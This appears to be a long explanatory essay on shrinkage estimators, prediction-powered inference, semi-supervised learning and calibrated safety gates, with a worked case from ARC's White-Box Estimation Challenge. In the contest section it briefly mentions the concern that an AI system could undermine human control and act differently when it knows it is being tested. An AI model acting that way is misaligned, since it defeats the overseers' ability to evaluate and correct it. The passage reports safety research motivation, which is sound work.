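A weight of 0.1 is safe when the prediction is off by up to 4.4 standard deviations, and a weight of 0.5 is safe up to 1.7. Beyond these limits, the harm grows with the square of the prediction error e.

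Without such a limit, the weight has to be estimated from the data. The evidence about e is the gap between the prediction and the measurement, and the expected square of that gap is V + e². A single quantity gives only one squared gap, which is noisy. With ten quantities, the average of the ten squared gaps is a much better guide to how accurate the predictions are overall.

### The James–Stein rule

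Take p quantities with true values θ₁ to θ_p. The baseline measures each one without bias, with independent normal noise of variance σ², and a model has fixed a prediction mᵢ for each in advance. Let S be the sum of the squared gaps (bᵢ − mᵢ)². The positive-part James–Stein rule moves every measurement the same fraction of the way to its prediction:

answerᵢ = bᵢ + w(mᵢ − bᵢ), with w = min(1, (p − 2)σ²/S).

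Apart from the 2, this is the ideal weight V/(V + e²) with the unknown V + e² replaced by S/p. The original rule, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, has no cap at 1, so it overshoots the predictions when the measurements are very close to them. *Data Integration for Estimating Subgroup-Specific Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (2026) credits the cap to Baranchik (1970).

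To see why the original rule works, set σ = 1 and replace p − 2 by any constant c. For normal noise, Stein's identity states that the average of (bᵢ − θᵢ) g(b) equals the average slope of g with respect to bᵢ. Applying it to the cross term in the squared error gives

total expected squared error = p − (2c(p − 2) − c²) E[1/S].

The baseline's total is p, so the rule is better than the baseline when c is between 0 and 2(p − 2), and best at c = p − 2. *Polynomials shrinkage estimators of a multivariate normal mean* (2021) attributes both results to the 1961 paper.

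With ten quantities, the total is 10 − 64 E[1/S]. If the predictions are exact, E[1/S] is 1/8 and the total is 2, compared with 10 for the baseline. The cap lowers it further, to about 1.3. If every prediction is off by five noise standard deviations, the original rule's total is 9.8, and it stays below 10 however wrong the predictions are.

The ten quantities can be unrelated, and *Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators* (2016) notes that the estimates can be pulled towards any vector. But the proof requires the predictions to be fixed in advance. If the model is trained on the same measurements, m depends on b and the identity no longer gives this formula. The noise variance must also be correct. For measurements with unequal variances, *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) describes a related rule with a similar guarantee, which holds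 only if the noise has been estimated correctly.

Weighting has a natural use in medicine, where randomised trials give unbiased but noisy estimates and records of ordinary care give precise but biased ones. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, pulled the trial estimates towards the observational ones. Their rules had a lower total error than the trial data alone in every condition they tested.

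### The total improves, but one quantity may not

The guarantee covers the sum of the ten squared errors. Suppose nine of the predictions are exact and the tenth is off by four standard deviations. The original rule lowers the total from 10 to 7.2. The squared error falls from 1 to about 0.47 for each of the nine quantities with an exact prediction, but rises from 1 to 2.9 for the tenth.

If the ten quantities are measurements of ten patients, halving the expected squared error for nine of them nearly triples it for the tenth.

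The cap limits how far each answer can move. S is at least as large as any single squared gap, so the capped rule moves an answer by at most (p − 2)σ²/|gap|, and never by more than the gap itself. The largest possible move is therefore √(p − 2) σ, or about 2.8 noise standard deviations with ten quantities. This limit holds in every case, with no assumption about the noise or the model. A wildly wrong prediction moves its own quantity less than a mildly wrong one does. With ten quantities, a gap of 100 noise standard deviations moves the answer by at most 0.08 standard deviations. But the other nine quantities then lose nearly all the benefit of their good predictions, because all ten share the same weight.

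### One or two quantities

Statisticians call an estimator *admissible* if no other estimator is at least as good for every true value and better for some. Stein proved in 1956 that the plain measurement is admissible only when estimating one or two quantities. According to *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (Brown and Zhao, 2012), most of the field had expected it to be admissible for any number.

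Brown and Zhao's geometry explains both the gain and the limit. Noise at right angles to the line from the predictions to the truth has p − 1 dimensions, and it tends to carry the measurements further from the predictions than the truth is. Pulling the measurements back toward the predictions undoes part of this. But there is also noise along the line, and the rule pulls hardest when the measurements have already landed too close to the predictions. This cancels the equivalent of one dimension's gain, leaving p − 2. With two quantities, p − 2 is zero, and the formula above becomes 2 + c² E[1/S], which is never below 2.

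The formula covers only rules of this one form. For a single quantity, though, there is a short proof that covers every rule. Set the noise variance to 1 and let β(θ) be the rule's bias when the true value is θ, with β′ its slope. The Cramér–Rao inequality, a general lower limit on variance, implies

expected squared error ≥ β² + (1 + β′)².

If the rule is never worse than the baseline, the left side is at most 1 everywhere, so β′ ≤ −β²/2. A negative bias would then fall without limit as θ rises, and a positive bias would grow without limit as θ falls. A bias of −0.5 at some θ, for example, would do this before θ had risen by 4. But a rule whose expected squared error is at most 1 cannot have a bias larger than 1 in magnitude. So the bias must be zero everywhere, and the original inequality then implies that the expected squared error is at least 1 everywhere.

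With one drone position, one unbiased measurement with normal noise and one prediction of unknown quality, any weight or gate that helps when the prediction is good must therefore do harm at some other size of error. To avoid that harm, the designer needs more information about e, such as a limit they can trust or past cases in which the same model made the same kind of error.

### Prediction-powered inference

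Averages offer a different way out, because an analyst can build a correction whose own average is known to be zero. Suppose a hospital wants the average severity of a condition across its scans. A radiologist has graded n of them, chosen at random, and a model has graded those and N others. The baseline is the mean of the radiologist's grades, Ȳ. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, estimate the average as

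Ȳ + λ (mean prediction on the N scans − mean prediction on the n scans).

The bracket is the correction and λ is its weight. If the model gives the graded scans higher severities on average than the others, the radiologist probably drew a severe batch, and the correction lowers the estimate. Both groups come from the same population, so the correction averages zero even if the model overstates every grade by the same amount. A weight fixed in advance therefore adds no bias. How much the correction helps depends on the correlation ρ between the model's grades and the radiologist's.

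Let σ_y² and σ_f² be the variances of the true grades and the predictions, and c their covariance. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) [σ_y² − 2λc + λ²σ_f²(1 + n/N)].

It is smallest at λ = c / (σ_f²(1 + n/N)). Putting that back and dividing by the variance of the plain mean, σ_y²/n, gives

1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N).

With ρ = 0.8, n = 100 and N = 900, this ratio is 0.424, as if the radiologist had graded 236 scans instead of 100. The earlier version of the method always used λ = 1. If the grades and predictions are equally spread out, that weight gives a ratio of 0.51 here and 1.51 with a weaker model at ρ = 0.3. A ratio of 1.51 is much worse than ignoring the model, while the best weight for the weaker model gives 0.92.

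The ratio is never above 1, and the estimated weight approaches the best one as n grows, so Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the tuned method as essentially never worse than the plain mean. Their simulation of a mean was consistent with this, but it used predictions whose correlations with the truth were 0.995, 0.71 and 0.45. The next calculation shows that, with Gaussian data and nearly unlimited predictions, even the weakest of these is good enough for the tuned method to do no worse than the plain mean once there are eight labels.

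### The price of estimating the weight

The hospital has to estimate λ from the same n graded scans. For Gaussian data, the estimated weight is independent of the sample means, so when N is unlimited, the weight's variance multiplied by σ_f²/σ_y² adds to the ratio. This addition gives the last term in the formula from Mani and colleagues, (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1), and makes tuning harmful when ρ² is below 1/(n − 2).

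The possible loss is small, however. In the worst case, the model's predictions are unrelated to the truth, and the variance is n/(n − 1) times that of the plain mean, exactly as if the radiologist had thrown away one graded scan. With 27 labels, that is an increase of 3.8%, compared with a possible reduction of more than half. Someone with a few dozen labels and a reasonable model would usually be right to use the weighted correction.

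For data that are not Gaussian, using the same labels twice also biases the estimate. Mani and colleagues analyse cross-fitting, which avoids this bias by splitting the labels into halves, applying the weight estimated from each half to the other, and averaging the results. When the predictions are unrelated to the labels, cross-fitting loses the equivalent of two labels instead of one. In the Gaussian case with 28 labels, the correlation has to exceed 0.29 instead of 0.20 to improve on the plain mean. Mani and colleagues also prove that, for any distribution, cross-fitting does worse than the plain mean if the expected squared error of the covariance estimate exceeds the squared covariance.

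Their tests on a data set of AlphaFold's protein predictions suggest that the Gaussian thresholds can be too low. The correlation was 0.81, so by the Gaussian formulas the gain should appear from 4 labels, or 8 with cross-fitting. In the tests it appeared only at about 10 and 20 labels, respectively.

The error bars are a more serious problem than the estimate, because the usual calculation treats the estimated weight as fixed in advance. Mani and colleagues prove that, without cross-fitting, one standard version always gives a smaller estimated variance than the plain mean, even when its true variance is larger. An analyst who chose the method with the narrowest interval would therefore always pick the tuned one. With 20 labels from the AlphaFold data, its intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than those of the plain mean or the cross-fitted version.

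Mani and colleagues recommend that analysts state beforehand a range for how good they think the model is, then compute which method does best across that range. In their worked example, no method was best across the whole range with 20 labels, but the tuned weight was with 50.

### Many averages at once

*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) combines PPI++ with James–Stein shrinkage to estimate many averages, such as the share of spiral galaxies in each part of the sky. PPI++ never relies entirely on the model's predictions. If the mean prediction is nearly right in every group, the best estimate is close to it, but PPI++ stays unbiased and keeps much of the noise in the labels. James–Stein shrinkage towards the predictions can remove that noise.

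1. For each average, the method computes the PPI++ estimate and its variance v.
2. It pulls each estimate towards the model's mean prediction for that group, with a weight of v/(v + ω), so that noisier estimates move further.
3. It chooses a single ω for all the groups, by minimising an estimate of the total squared error.

The third step estimates the squared error of the mean prediction without the true value. If unlabelled cases are unlimited, the expected squared gap between the PPI++ estimate and the mean prediction is v plus this squared error. Subtracting v from the observed squared gap therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the squared error. The estimate is poor for one group but good when averaged over hundreds of groups.

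The guarantee is correspondingly weaker than James–Stein's. The method's mean squared error is at most that of PPI++ or of the mean predictions, whichever is smaller, plus a term that tends to zero as the number of averages grows. This does not cover a small number of averages, such as ten, or the error on any individual average. The theory also assumes the variances and correlations are known, but in practice the analyst estimates them from the same few labels.

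The table gives mean squared errors, in thousandths. The artificial test had 200 averages to estimate, each with 20 labelled and 80 unlabelled cases. The other test used Amazon reviews, with predictions from the language model BERT before and after it was tuned for the task.

| Method | Artificial, good model | Artificial, flawed model | Amazon, untuned model | Amazon, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
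| Plain mean | 3.14 | 3.14 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Mean prediction | 0.27 | 34.3 | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| PPI++ | 2.64 | 2.66 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Plain mean, pulled towards predictions | 0.27 | 3.82 | 16.0 | 3.8 |
| Both stages | 0.27 | 2.50 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

The combined method had the lowest error in every column. In the row above it, pulling the plain mean straight towards a flawed model's predictions raised the error by about a fifth, even with 200 averages to learn the weight from. The James–Stein theorem assumes equal noise in every quantity, but the noise in this example is unequal.

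Li and Ignatiadis also counted how many of the individual Amazon averages were estimated more accurately than by the plain mean. The figure was 71% with the untuned model and 81% with the tuned one, so the estimates were worse for about 29% and 19% of the averages. Some of that is chance, since even a rule that improves every estimate in expectation will sometimes have a larger error than the plain mean.

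### Classifiers that learn from unlabelled cases

Semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones, raises the same question. The baseline is the supervised classifier, trained on the labelled cases alone. The unlabelled cases can show how the inputs cluster, but this information is misleading if the clusters do not match the classes. The engineer has to decide how far to move away from the baseline.

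*Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2015) proposes a worst-case rule for models that assign probabilities to the data. The rule scores a candidate by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the candidate gives to the labelled and unlabelled cases together.

1. For a candidate model and one possible labelling of the unlabelled cases, compute the candidate's log-likelihood minus that of the supervised model.
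2. Take the smallest value of this difference over all possible labellings.
3. Choose the candidate for which that smallest value is largest.

The supervised model is one of the candidates and scores zero against itself, so the chosen model scores at least zero under every labelling, including the true one. The chosen model therefore fits the full training set at least as well as the supervised model, even though the missing labels are unknown.

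For linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a normal distribution with a common covariance, Loog shows that the gain is essentially always strict. Under any labelling, the best-fitting class averages, weighted by class size, must sum to the average of all the inputs. The supervised averages come only from the labelled cases and almost never satisfy this, so for every labelling some model fits better than the supervised one. A minimax argument then gives a single model that fits better under every labelling.

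The guarantee covers only log-likelihood on the cases at hand, not accuracy or performance on new cases. In Loog's experiments, however, both log-likelihood and error rate improved on separate test sets.

Many popular classifiers cannot have even this guarantee. They give each case a score s and predict its class from the sign of s. Training minimises a margin-based loss, which depends only on the product ys, where y is the true class, coded as +1 or −1. For logistic regression and support vector machines, this loss never rises as ys grows. Krijthe and Loog (2016) prove in *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning* that, for linear classifiers with such losses, no semi-supervised method can guarantee an improvement over the supervised classifier.

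Suppose every other classifier has a higher loss on the labelled cases than the supervised classifier. If a new classifier raises the score of an unlabelled case whose true label is −1, the loss on that case does not fall. The same is true if it lowers the score and the true label is +1. So for any classifier other than the supervised one, there is a labelling of the unlabelled cases under which its total loss is higher than the supervised classifier's.

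Squared loss, (1 − y s)², is an exception because it rises again when a score is too large. If an unlabelled case has a score of 3, its loss is 4 under one label and 16 under the other. Lowering the score to 2 reduces the loss whichever label is right, to 1 or 9 respectively.

The impossibility result concerns the worst-case labelling, which may be absurd, so unlabelled cases may still help logistic regression. The result shows that any benefit depends on an assumption about how the labels relate to the inputs, which the engineer has to defend on other grounds.

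### Weights and switches compared

For three or more quantities with normal noise, we can calculate which approach does better. The table shows the total expected squared error for the earlier example of ten quantities with unit noise. The switch accepts all ten predictions unless S exceeds 18.3, the threshold of a conventional 5% test. The weight follows the original James–Stein rule.

| Error in each prediction | Always use predictions | Baseline | Switch | Weight |
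|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| 1.41 | 20 | 10 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 250 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.8 |

When the predictions are exact, the switch does slightly better than the weight because it usually uses them in full. When the predictions have moderate errors, the switch does worse than the baseline, as pretest estimators generally do, while the weight still removes a quarter to two-fifths of the baseline's error. When the prediction errors are large, both methods perform close to the baseline.

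For a single quantity, admissibility rules out such a clean result. Zhang, Ham and Jasin analyse a switch that pools a new experiment with all the past ones unless a test finds a significant difference between them. They prove that, with many past experiments, the switch has a higher error than the better of always pooling and never pooling has, whatever the bias. With the 10% test they use, their formula puts the switch's error at about half the baseline's when the bias is a fifth of a standard error, and at nearly twice the baseline's when the bias is two standard errors. When the bias is very large, the two errors are almost equal.

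They also simulated weights estimated from the data, which did worse than the baseline when the bias was large, mostly because of how the method divides the data. To keep the weight independent of the final estimate, the method used 80 of the new experiment's 100 observations to set the weight and only 20 for the estimate. A weight near zero therefore returned the average of 20 observations, with a variance of 3.2, instead of the average of all 100, with a variance of 0.64. For a bias of 5, Zhang and colleagues' approximation for one of their weighting rules gives an error of about 2.9, more than four times the baseline's. A weighting rule has a real fallback only if a weight of zero returns the baseline estimate computed from all the data.

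If each past experiment has its own weight and the experiments' biases vary widely, the weights can reproduce the average of the 80 observations, including its noise. The variance then approaches 0.8, which is again worse than never using the past experiments.

The choice between a switch and a weight also affects what an engineer can say about a single answer. When a switch rejects a correction, the output is the baseline's answer, and everything known about the baseline's failures still applies. A weight is rarely exactly zero, so nearly every output contains some of the learned model's answer. This matters little when results are averaged, but a radiologist who knows what the baseline's artefacts look like would now see them mixed with faint ones from a network.

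## A worked case: correcting an analytic estimate of a neural network's average output

In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe, opened a public contest to estimate the average output of a neural network. Contestants received a structured estimator that uses only the network's weights, and many tried to correct its errors. Three of their write-ups describe the corrections that worked, the ones that failed, and how the contestants decided which to keep.

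### The contest and its purpose

Each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of random weights, then a function called ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Contestants get the weights and must estimate the average value of each unit in the final layer over random, normally distributed inputs. The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. The organisers obtained reference values this way, using a billion inputs per network. In the first prize round, contestants could use only about 1/15,000 of that computation, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

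An entry's score is

mean squared error × max(0.1, share of the budget used),

and lower is better. For plain sampling, doubling the number of inputs halves the error and doubles the second factor, so there is nothing to gain from using more than a tenth of the budget. All three entries used about a tenth or less, which makes their scores about a tenth of their squared errors.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimates that don't rely on sampling because it ultimately hopes to answer questions such as whether an AI system would ever undermine human control. Such behaviour could be too rare to appear in any feasible sample, and ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* adds that a highly intelligent system may not fall for staged tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million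 probability. Anyone who knows this structure can estimate each probability from a few million samples and multiply the estimates, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is deduced from the network's structure, and conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always match sampling with the same amount of computation. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) announced a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, to a stronger conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always beat sampling. The original conjecture remains open.

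Contestants could still sample, and the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The Phase 1 networks had 32 layers of 256 units. For Phase 2, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make analytic methods more competitive.

### Covariance propagation

The baseline estimator is covariance propagation, which carries a mean and a covariance matrix through the network instead of individual inputs.

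1. It starts with the inputs' mean μ, which is zero, and their covariance Σ, the identity matrix.
2. At each weight matrix W, μ becomes Wμ and Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step is exact if μ and Σ are right.
3. At each ReLU, it treats the values as jointly normal. If a unit has mean m and standard deviation s, and α = m/s, its mean after the ReLU is mΦ(α) + sφ(α), where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. A similar formula gives the variance.
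4. It multiplies the covariance between two units i and j by Φ(αᵢ)Φ(αⱼ), the product of their chances of being above zero.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every layer and returns the final means.

The assumption of normality holds exactly only in the first layer. Later layers add up values that earlier ReLUs have cut off at zero, and these sums are only approximately normal. Each later layer therefore introduces a small error that carries forward through the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, conjecture that with L layers of n units, the squared error relative to the output's variance is at most a constant times (L/n)². This limit is 1/64 as large for the Phase 2 networks as for the Phase 1 networks. The baseline's measured squared error fell about 21-fold, from 8.37 × 10⁻⁵ in Phase 1 to 4.05 ×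 10⁻⁶ in Phase 2.

Almost none of the error arises in the last step. In the final layer of the Phase 1 networks, a typical unit's mean before the ReLU is about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so the ReLU rarely changes the unit's value. With m = 3.2 and s = 1, the formula gives a mean output of 3.2002. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026), which describes entry 317660, attributes 99% of the analytic error to wrong means and standard deviations from earlier layers. A correction to the final answer has to undo those accumulated errors without information about how they arose.

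### A single scale factor

In *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, pscamillo (2026), the contestant behind entry 314331, found that much of the accumulated error comes from the baseline overestimating the Phase 1 networks' average outputs by a nearly constant proportion. Multiplying the baseline's answers by 0.9921 corrects this, so the learned correction is r(x) = −0.0079 b(x). It cut the squared error on 100 public networks from 8.37 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.59 × 10⁻⁵, about a threefold reduction, with almost no extra computation. pscamillo had started with a regression on 15 features, but all of its benefit came from this one factor.

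A figure from entry 317660 supports the result. Answering zero for every unit gives a squared error of about 0.91, which is therefore the mean square of the true values. The baseline's answers are slightly larger, with a mean square of about 0.92. If they are too large by 0.79%, the excess adds 0.0079² × 0.92, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, to the squared error, which is close to the measured reduction of 5.8 × 10⁻⁵.

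pscamillo tested the factor by estimating it on 80 networks and applying it to the other 20, for five different splits. The error on the held-out networks fell by a factor of between 2.7 and 3.6. That is strong evidence for the average, but the correction doesn't help every network. A network whose own best factor is above 0.99605, halfway between 0.9921 and 1, gets a worse answer. The best factors had a mean of 0.9916 and a standard deviation of 0.0027, so if they are roughly normally distributed, the correction does harm on about 5% of networks. The highest was 1.0010. For that network, the correction would have raised the squared error by about 7 × 10⁻⁵, nearly as much as the baseline's average error.

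More flexible corrections did not help. pscamillo trained tree-based models to predict the remaining error from each unit's estimated mean and variance and its true skewness and kurtosis, which describe how its distribution departs from a normal one. On unseen networks, the models explained 94% of the variation in the error at layer 2, but less in deeper layers and none in the final ones. A correction from one of these models raised the final-layer error by about 5%. That model had explained 23% of the variation in its training data, but on unseen networks it did no better than a copy trained on shuffled labels, so it had only fitted noise.

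pscamillo also compared the scale factor with a more elaborate analytic method, which tracks third-order statistics as well as means and covariances and costs about 500 times as much. The average squared error was 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ with the factor and 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ with the third-order method. The factor won on 8 of 12 networks, which would happen by chance about 19% of the time if the methods were equally good. The test shows that the expensive method had no clear advantage at this depth, but it doesn't establish that the factor is better.

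### Training on cleaner features than the system will see

Entry 317660 combines sampling with the analytic method. It runs about 5,500 evenly spread inputs through the first 31 layers, moves the resulting means and covariances slightly towards those from covariance propagation, and uses the Gaussian formula for the last layer. Two further terms adjust for skewness and kurtosis. In an early version without these terms or any trained correction, doubling the number of inputs reduced the squared error by only 7%. If doubling the inputs halves the squared error due to sampling, about 86% of that version's squared error came from bias, which more sampling would not remove.

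The developers trained a correction to remove this bias. For each unit, it takes a weighted sum of features, multiplies it by the unit's standard deviation, and adds the result to the unit's answer. They fitted the weights on networks they had generated, using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. One feature, α, gives the unit's mean when multiplied by the standard deviation, so the correction can reproduce a scale factor like pscamillo's. Other features measure the gap between the sampled and analytic moments, information that pscamillo's models did not have.

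The first version of the correction used features computed from so many samples that they contained almost no noise. It removed 60% of the bias in offline tests, but in the actual system the squared error rose to 9.08 × 10⁻⁶. The developers don't say exactly which version this replaced, but their last two submissions without a correction had errors of 6.65 × 10⁻⁶ and 6.12 × 10⁻⁶. The most useful features were the gaps, which are noisy when computed from only 5,500 samples.

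Suppose the error to remove is a gap with a mean square of 1, and the system measures the gap with independent noise of variance 4. Subtracting k times the measured gap leaves a mean squared error of

(1 − k)² + 4k².

Training on clean features gives k = 1, which removes all the error offline but leaves an error of 4 in use, compared with 1 without any correction. Training on the noisy features gives k = 0.2, which reduces the error in use to 0.8. The best weight in shrinkage is calculated the same way.

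When the developers refitted the correction on the noisy features, the squared error fell to 4.99 × 10⁻⁶, about 18% below the error without the correction. Adding one more feature and training on 200 networks instead of 48 reduced the error to 4.73 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the inputs of that version reduced the error only to 3.73 × 10⁻⁶, so by the same reasoning nearly 60% of the 4.73 × 10⁻⁶ was still bias.

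They also tried adding small neural networks to the correction. One that started at zero reduced the held-out error by 2.95%, while another, trained from scratch without the zero start, raised it by 48%. Adding α³ and α⁴ to the ridge regression reduced the held-out error by 3.76%. More than half of the units had an α beyond ±3, and the developers think most of the remaining predictable error was in this range. The neural network used tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, so it was poorly suited to this range.

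### Blending two kinds of error

Entry 328274, described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gives covariance propagation a weight of 0.75 and a sampled estimate a weight of 0.25. In the notation b(x) + w r(x), b(x) is the covariance propagation estimate, r(x) is the sampled estimate minus b(x), and w = 0.25. The correction comes from sampling instead of a trained model, but it is weighted in the same way.

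On 100 public Phase 2 networks, the baseline scored A = 4.05 × 10⁻⁷ and the sampled estimate B = 10.74 × 10⁻⁷, so the sampled estimate was more than two and a half times worse. The correlation between their errors was only 0.0382. In units of 10⁻⁷, the average product of the two errors is therefore

C = 0.0382 × √(4.05 × 10.74) = 0.252.

If the baseline has weight v, the blend's score is

v²A + (1 − v)²B + 2v(1 − v)C,

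which is lowest at

v = (B − C)/(A + B − 2C) = 10.49/14.29 = 0.734.

The developers had fixed the weight at 0.75 before measuring any of this. At that weight, the three terms are 2.28, 0.67 and 0.09, which sum to 3.04. The blend therefore scored 24.8% lower than the baseline, and the best weight would have lowered its score by only another 0.1%.

The weight of 0.75 also left a wide margin for error. With the measured values of A and B, the blend beats the baseline as long as the correlation between the two estimates' errors is below about 0.44. If the errors are uncorrelated, the blend does better whenever the sampled estimate's squared error is less than seven times the baseline's. The developers suggest that the errors are nearly unrelated because one comes from the normal assumption and the other from sampling noise. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

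The blend used 9.3% of the computing budget and the baseline 2.4%. The scoring rule treats both as 10%, so the blend's extra computation did not lower its score. A user who needs to limit every operation would need to compare the blend with the best analytic estimate that uses the same amount of computation.

### Too few test networks

The estimated improvement from the first eight networks was 32.2%, instead of 24.8%. This overestimate did no harm because the developers had already fixed the weight and used the eight networks only to check that the system was working properly.

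A small test misled entry 317660's developers. The product in step 4 of covariance propagation is the first term of an infinite series, and they tested whether using the whole series would help. On five networks, the extra terms seemed to make the estimate worse. On all 100 networks, the full series reduced the baseline's squared error by 6.5%. After that, the developers used all 100 networks to decide which changes to adopt.

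The blend's developers also tried adding the second term of the same series, but dropped it after it raised the error by 1.2% on the one newly generated network they tested. The Phase 2 networks have a different shape, so the term may not help there, but one network is weak evidence for rejecting it.

A change that helps one system may also do little for another. Adding the full series to the hybrid in entry 317660 improved it by only 0.36%, because the hybrid takes most of its covariance from samples. A held-out test of a correction therefore applies only to the baseline used in that test.

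Using the same 100 networks for every decision risks selecting changes that happen to suit those networks but don't help on others. To limit this risk, the developers set a numerical target before each experiment and did not change it afterwards. For example, they rejected a fixed choice of sample points that improved the result by 4.4%, because the target was 5%. Other fixed choices gave results ranging from slightly worse to 8.9% better, so the 4.4% was partly luck. Over their eight submissions, the squared error on the 100 networks fell by 57%. The official score, measured on 50 different networks, fell by 51%, so most of the improvement carried over.

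### No gate for the individual network

The contestants used all of these gates during development. They compared versions, kept the better one and applied it to every network, so G(x) was the same for all networks. None of the three entries checks its correction on each network or falls back to the baseline if the correction looks wrong. If pscamillo's factor makes the estimate worse for about 5% of networks, the entry returns the worse estimate for each of them. A gate for each network could have improved the blend only slightly, because even choosing the best weight for each network from the true answers would have improved the score by only another 1.7%.

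The write-ups are the contestants' own reports, and AI models did much of the work and writing. The official grader independently checked the final scores (4.47 × 10⁻⁷ for entry 317660, 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ for pscamillo's entry and 3.00 × 10⁻⁷ for the blend, which competed in the other phase), but not the experiments that led to them. The contestants also disagree about which sampling score to compare against. The write-up for entry 317660 gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ as the best score for plain sampling in Phase 1, which pscamillo's entry narrowly beats. pscamillo gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the contest's sampling reference, which is almost four times better than that entry's score. Neither Phase 1 entry was close to the best, as Team Puffi reported a public score of 9.09 × 10⁻⁸ in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

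pscamillo's factor also applies only to networks of the Phase 1 shape. The bias grows with depth and shrinks with width, so the shallower, wider Phase 2 networks need a factor closer to 1. The baseline's typical error on them is about 0.002. If their outputs are about as large as in Phase 1, multiplying by 0.9921 would move the answers by about 0.0076, leaving a typical error of at least 0.0056. The correction that cut the squared error to a third in Phase 1 would then have made it more than seven times larger.

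## How the guarantee fails in use

pscamillo's scale factor passed a fair held-out test but would have failed once the networks changed. A gated system can lose its guarantee in the same way when a condition that held during calibration stops holding in use. In other failures the guarantee still holds but no longer protects anyone, for example because the baseline has become useless.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

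Conformal risk control keeps the rate of harmful admissions within the budget α only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Under distribution shift the rate can rise, but only so far. Let P be the distribution of cases during calibration and Q the distribution in use. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event A:

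d = max |P(A) − Q(A)|.

One such event is that the gate admits a correction and the correction does harm. If this has a probability of at most α under P, its probability under Q is at most

α + d.

At a distance of 0.1, a 5% budget can therefore turn into a harm rate of 15%. Suppose 5% of a drone fleet's flights suffer harm. Then a tenth of the fleet's flights, all previously unharmed, move to a city where the gate always admits the correction and the correction always does harm. The original 5% are still harmed, and the flights in the new city add 10 percentage points.

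If the correction has a cap c, the distance d also limits the average harm. The correction can then change the absolute error by at most c in either direction, so the shift can raise E[G Δ] by at most 2cd. With a cap of 3 metres and a distance of 0.1, the limit is 0.6 metres. Without a cap, a rare new kind of case can raise the mean error by any amount.

Estimating d for inputs as complex as scans would take an unrealistic number of cases. The share of cases that the gate admits gives a partial warning, because admission is also an event. If the share falls from 60% to 35%, and the fall is too large to be chance, d is at least about 0.25. A steady share does not rule out a large d. If a camera slips on its mount, its pictures may look normal while every position computed from them is wrong, and only new labelled cases would reveal the error.

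The usual remedy is to recalibrate on labelled cases from the new conditions. A designer who can bound d in advance could instead calibrate to a budget of α − d, but that budget is zero once d reaches α.

### Margins for a cruise controller

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, tested calibrated margins under deliberate shifts. Their simulated cruise control has to stay at least 3 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel behind the car in front. A learned policy, fixed after training, proposes how hard to accelerate or brake, and a filter checks the proposal:

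1. The filter predicts the situation a tenth of a second ahead under several assumptions about the car's mass, the slope of the road and the strength of the engine and brakes.
2. It changes the proposed action as little as possible so that every prediction keeps the required distance with a margin to spare.
3. If it finds no such action, the car brakes as hard as it can.

Zhou and colleagues used 500 prediction errors recorded under normal conditions to set the margin at a level that 90% of new errors should stay below. An adaptive version raises the margin when recent errors have been larger. They then ran tests that added heavier cars, slopes, weaker actuators, and lead cars that braked or kept stopping.

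The car kept the required distance throughout 144 of 180 episodes with the fixed margin and 161 with the adaptive margin. But on another set of 180 episodes, a fixed margin tuned beforehand kept 162 safe and the adaptive margin kept 158, a difference that chance could explain. The adaptive margin seems to help mainly when the fixed margin is too small.

In the largest comparison, the adaptive version was safe in 94.3% of 2,400 episodes. A conventional filter with no calibrated margin was safe in 99.0%. This filter checked each action against all eight combinations of mass, slope and actuator strength, and limited how quickly the car could approach the required distance. None of the methods in this comparison caused a collision. In a separate timing test, the adaptive version ran in 21% less time.

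The 90% level applies to a single step, not to a whole episode, which can have 500 steps. Even if each step had only a 0.1% chance of failure, independently of the others, about 39% of 500-step episodes would contain at least one failure. The theorem also subtracts the total variation distance from the 90%, and Zhou and colleagues did not estimate that distance. To turn a limit on the prediction error into a limit on the following distance, the theorem requires a margin about 1.8 times the default system's starting margin.

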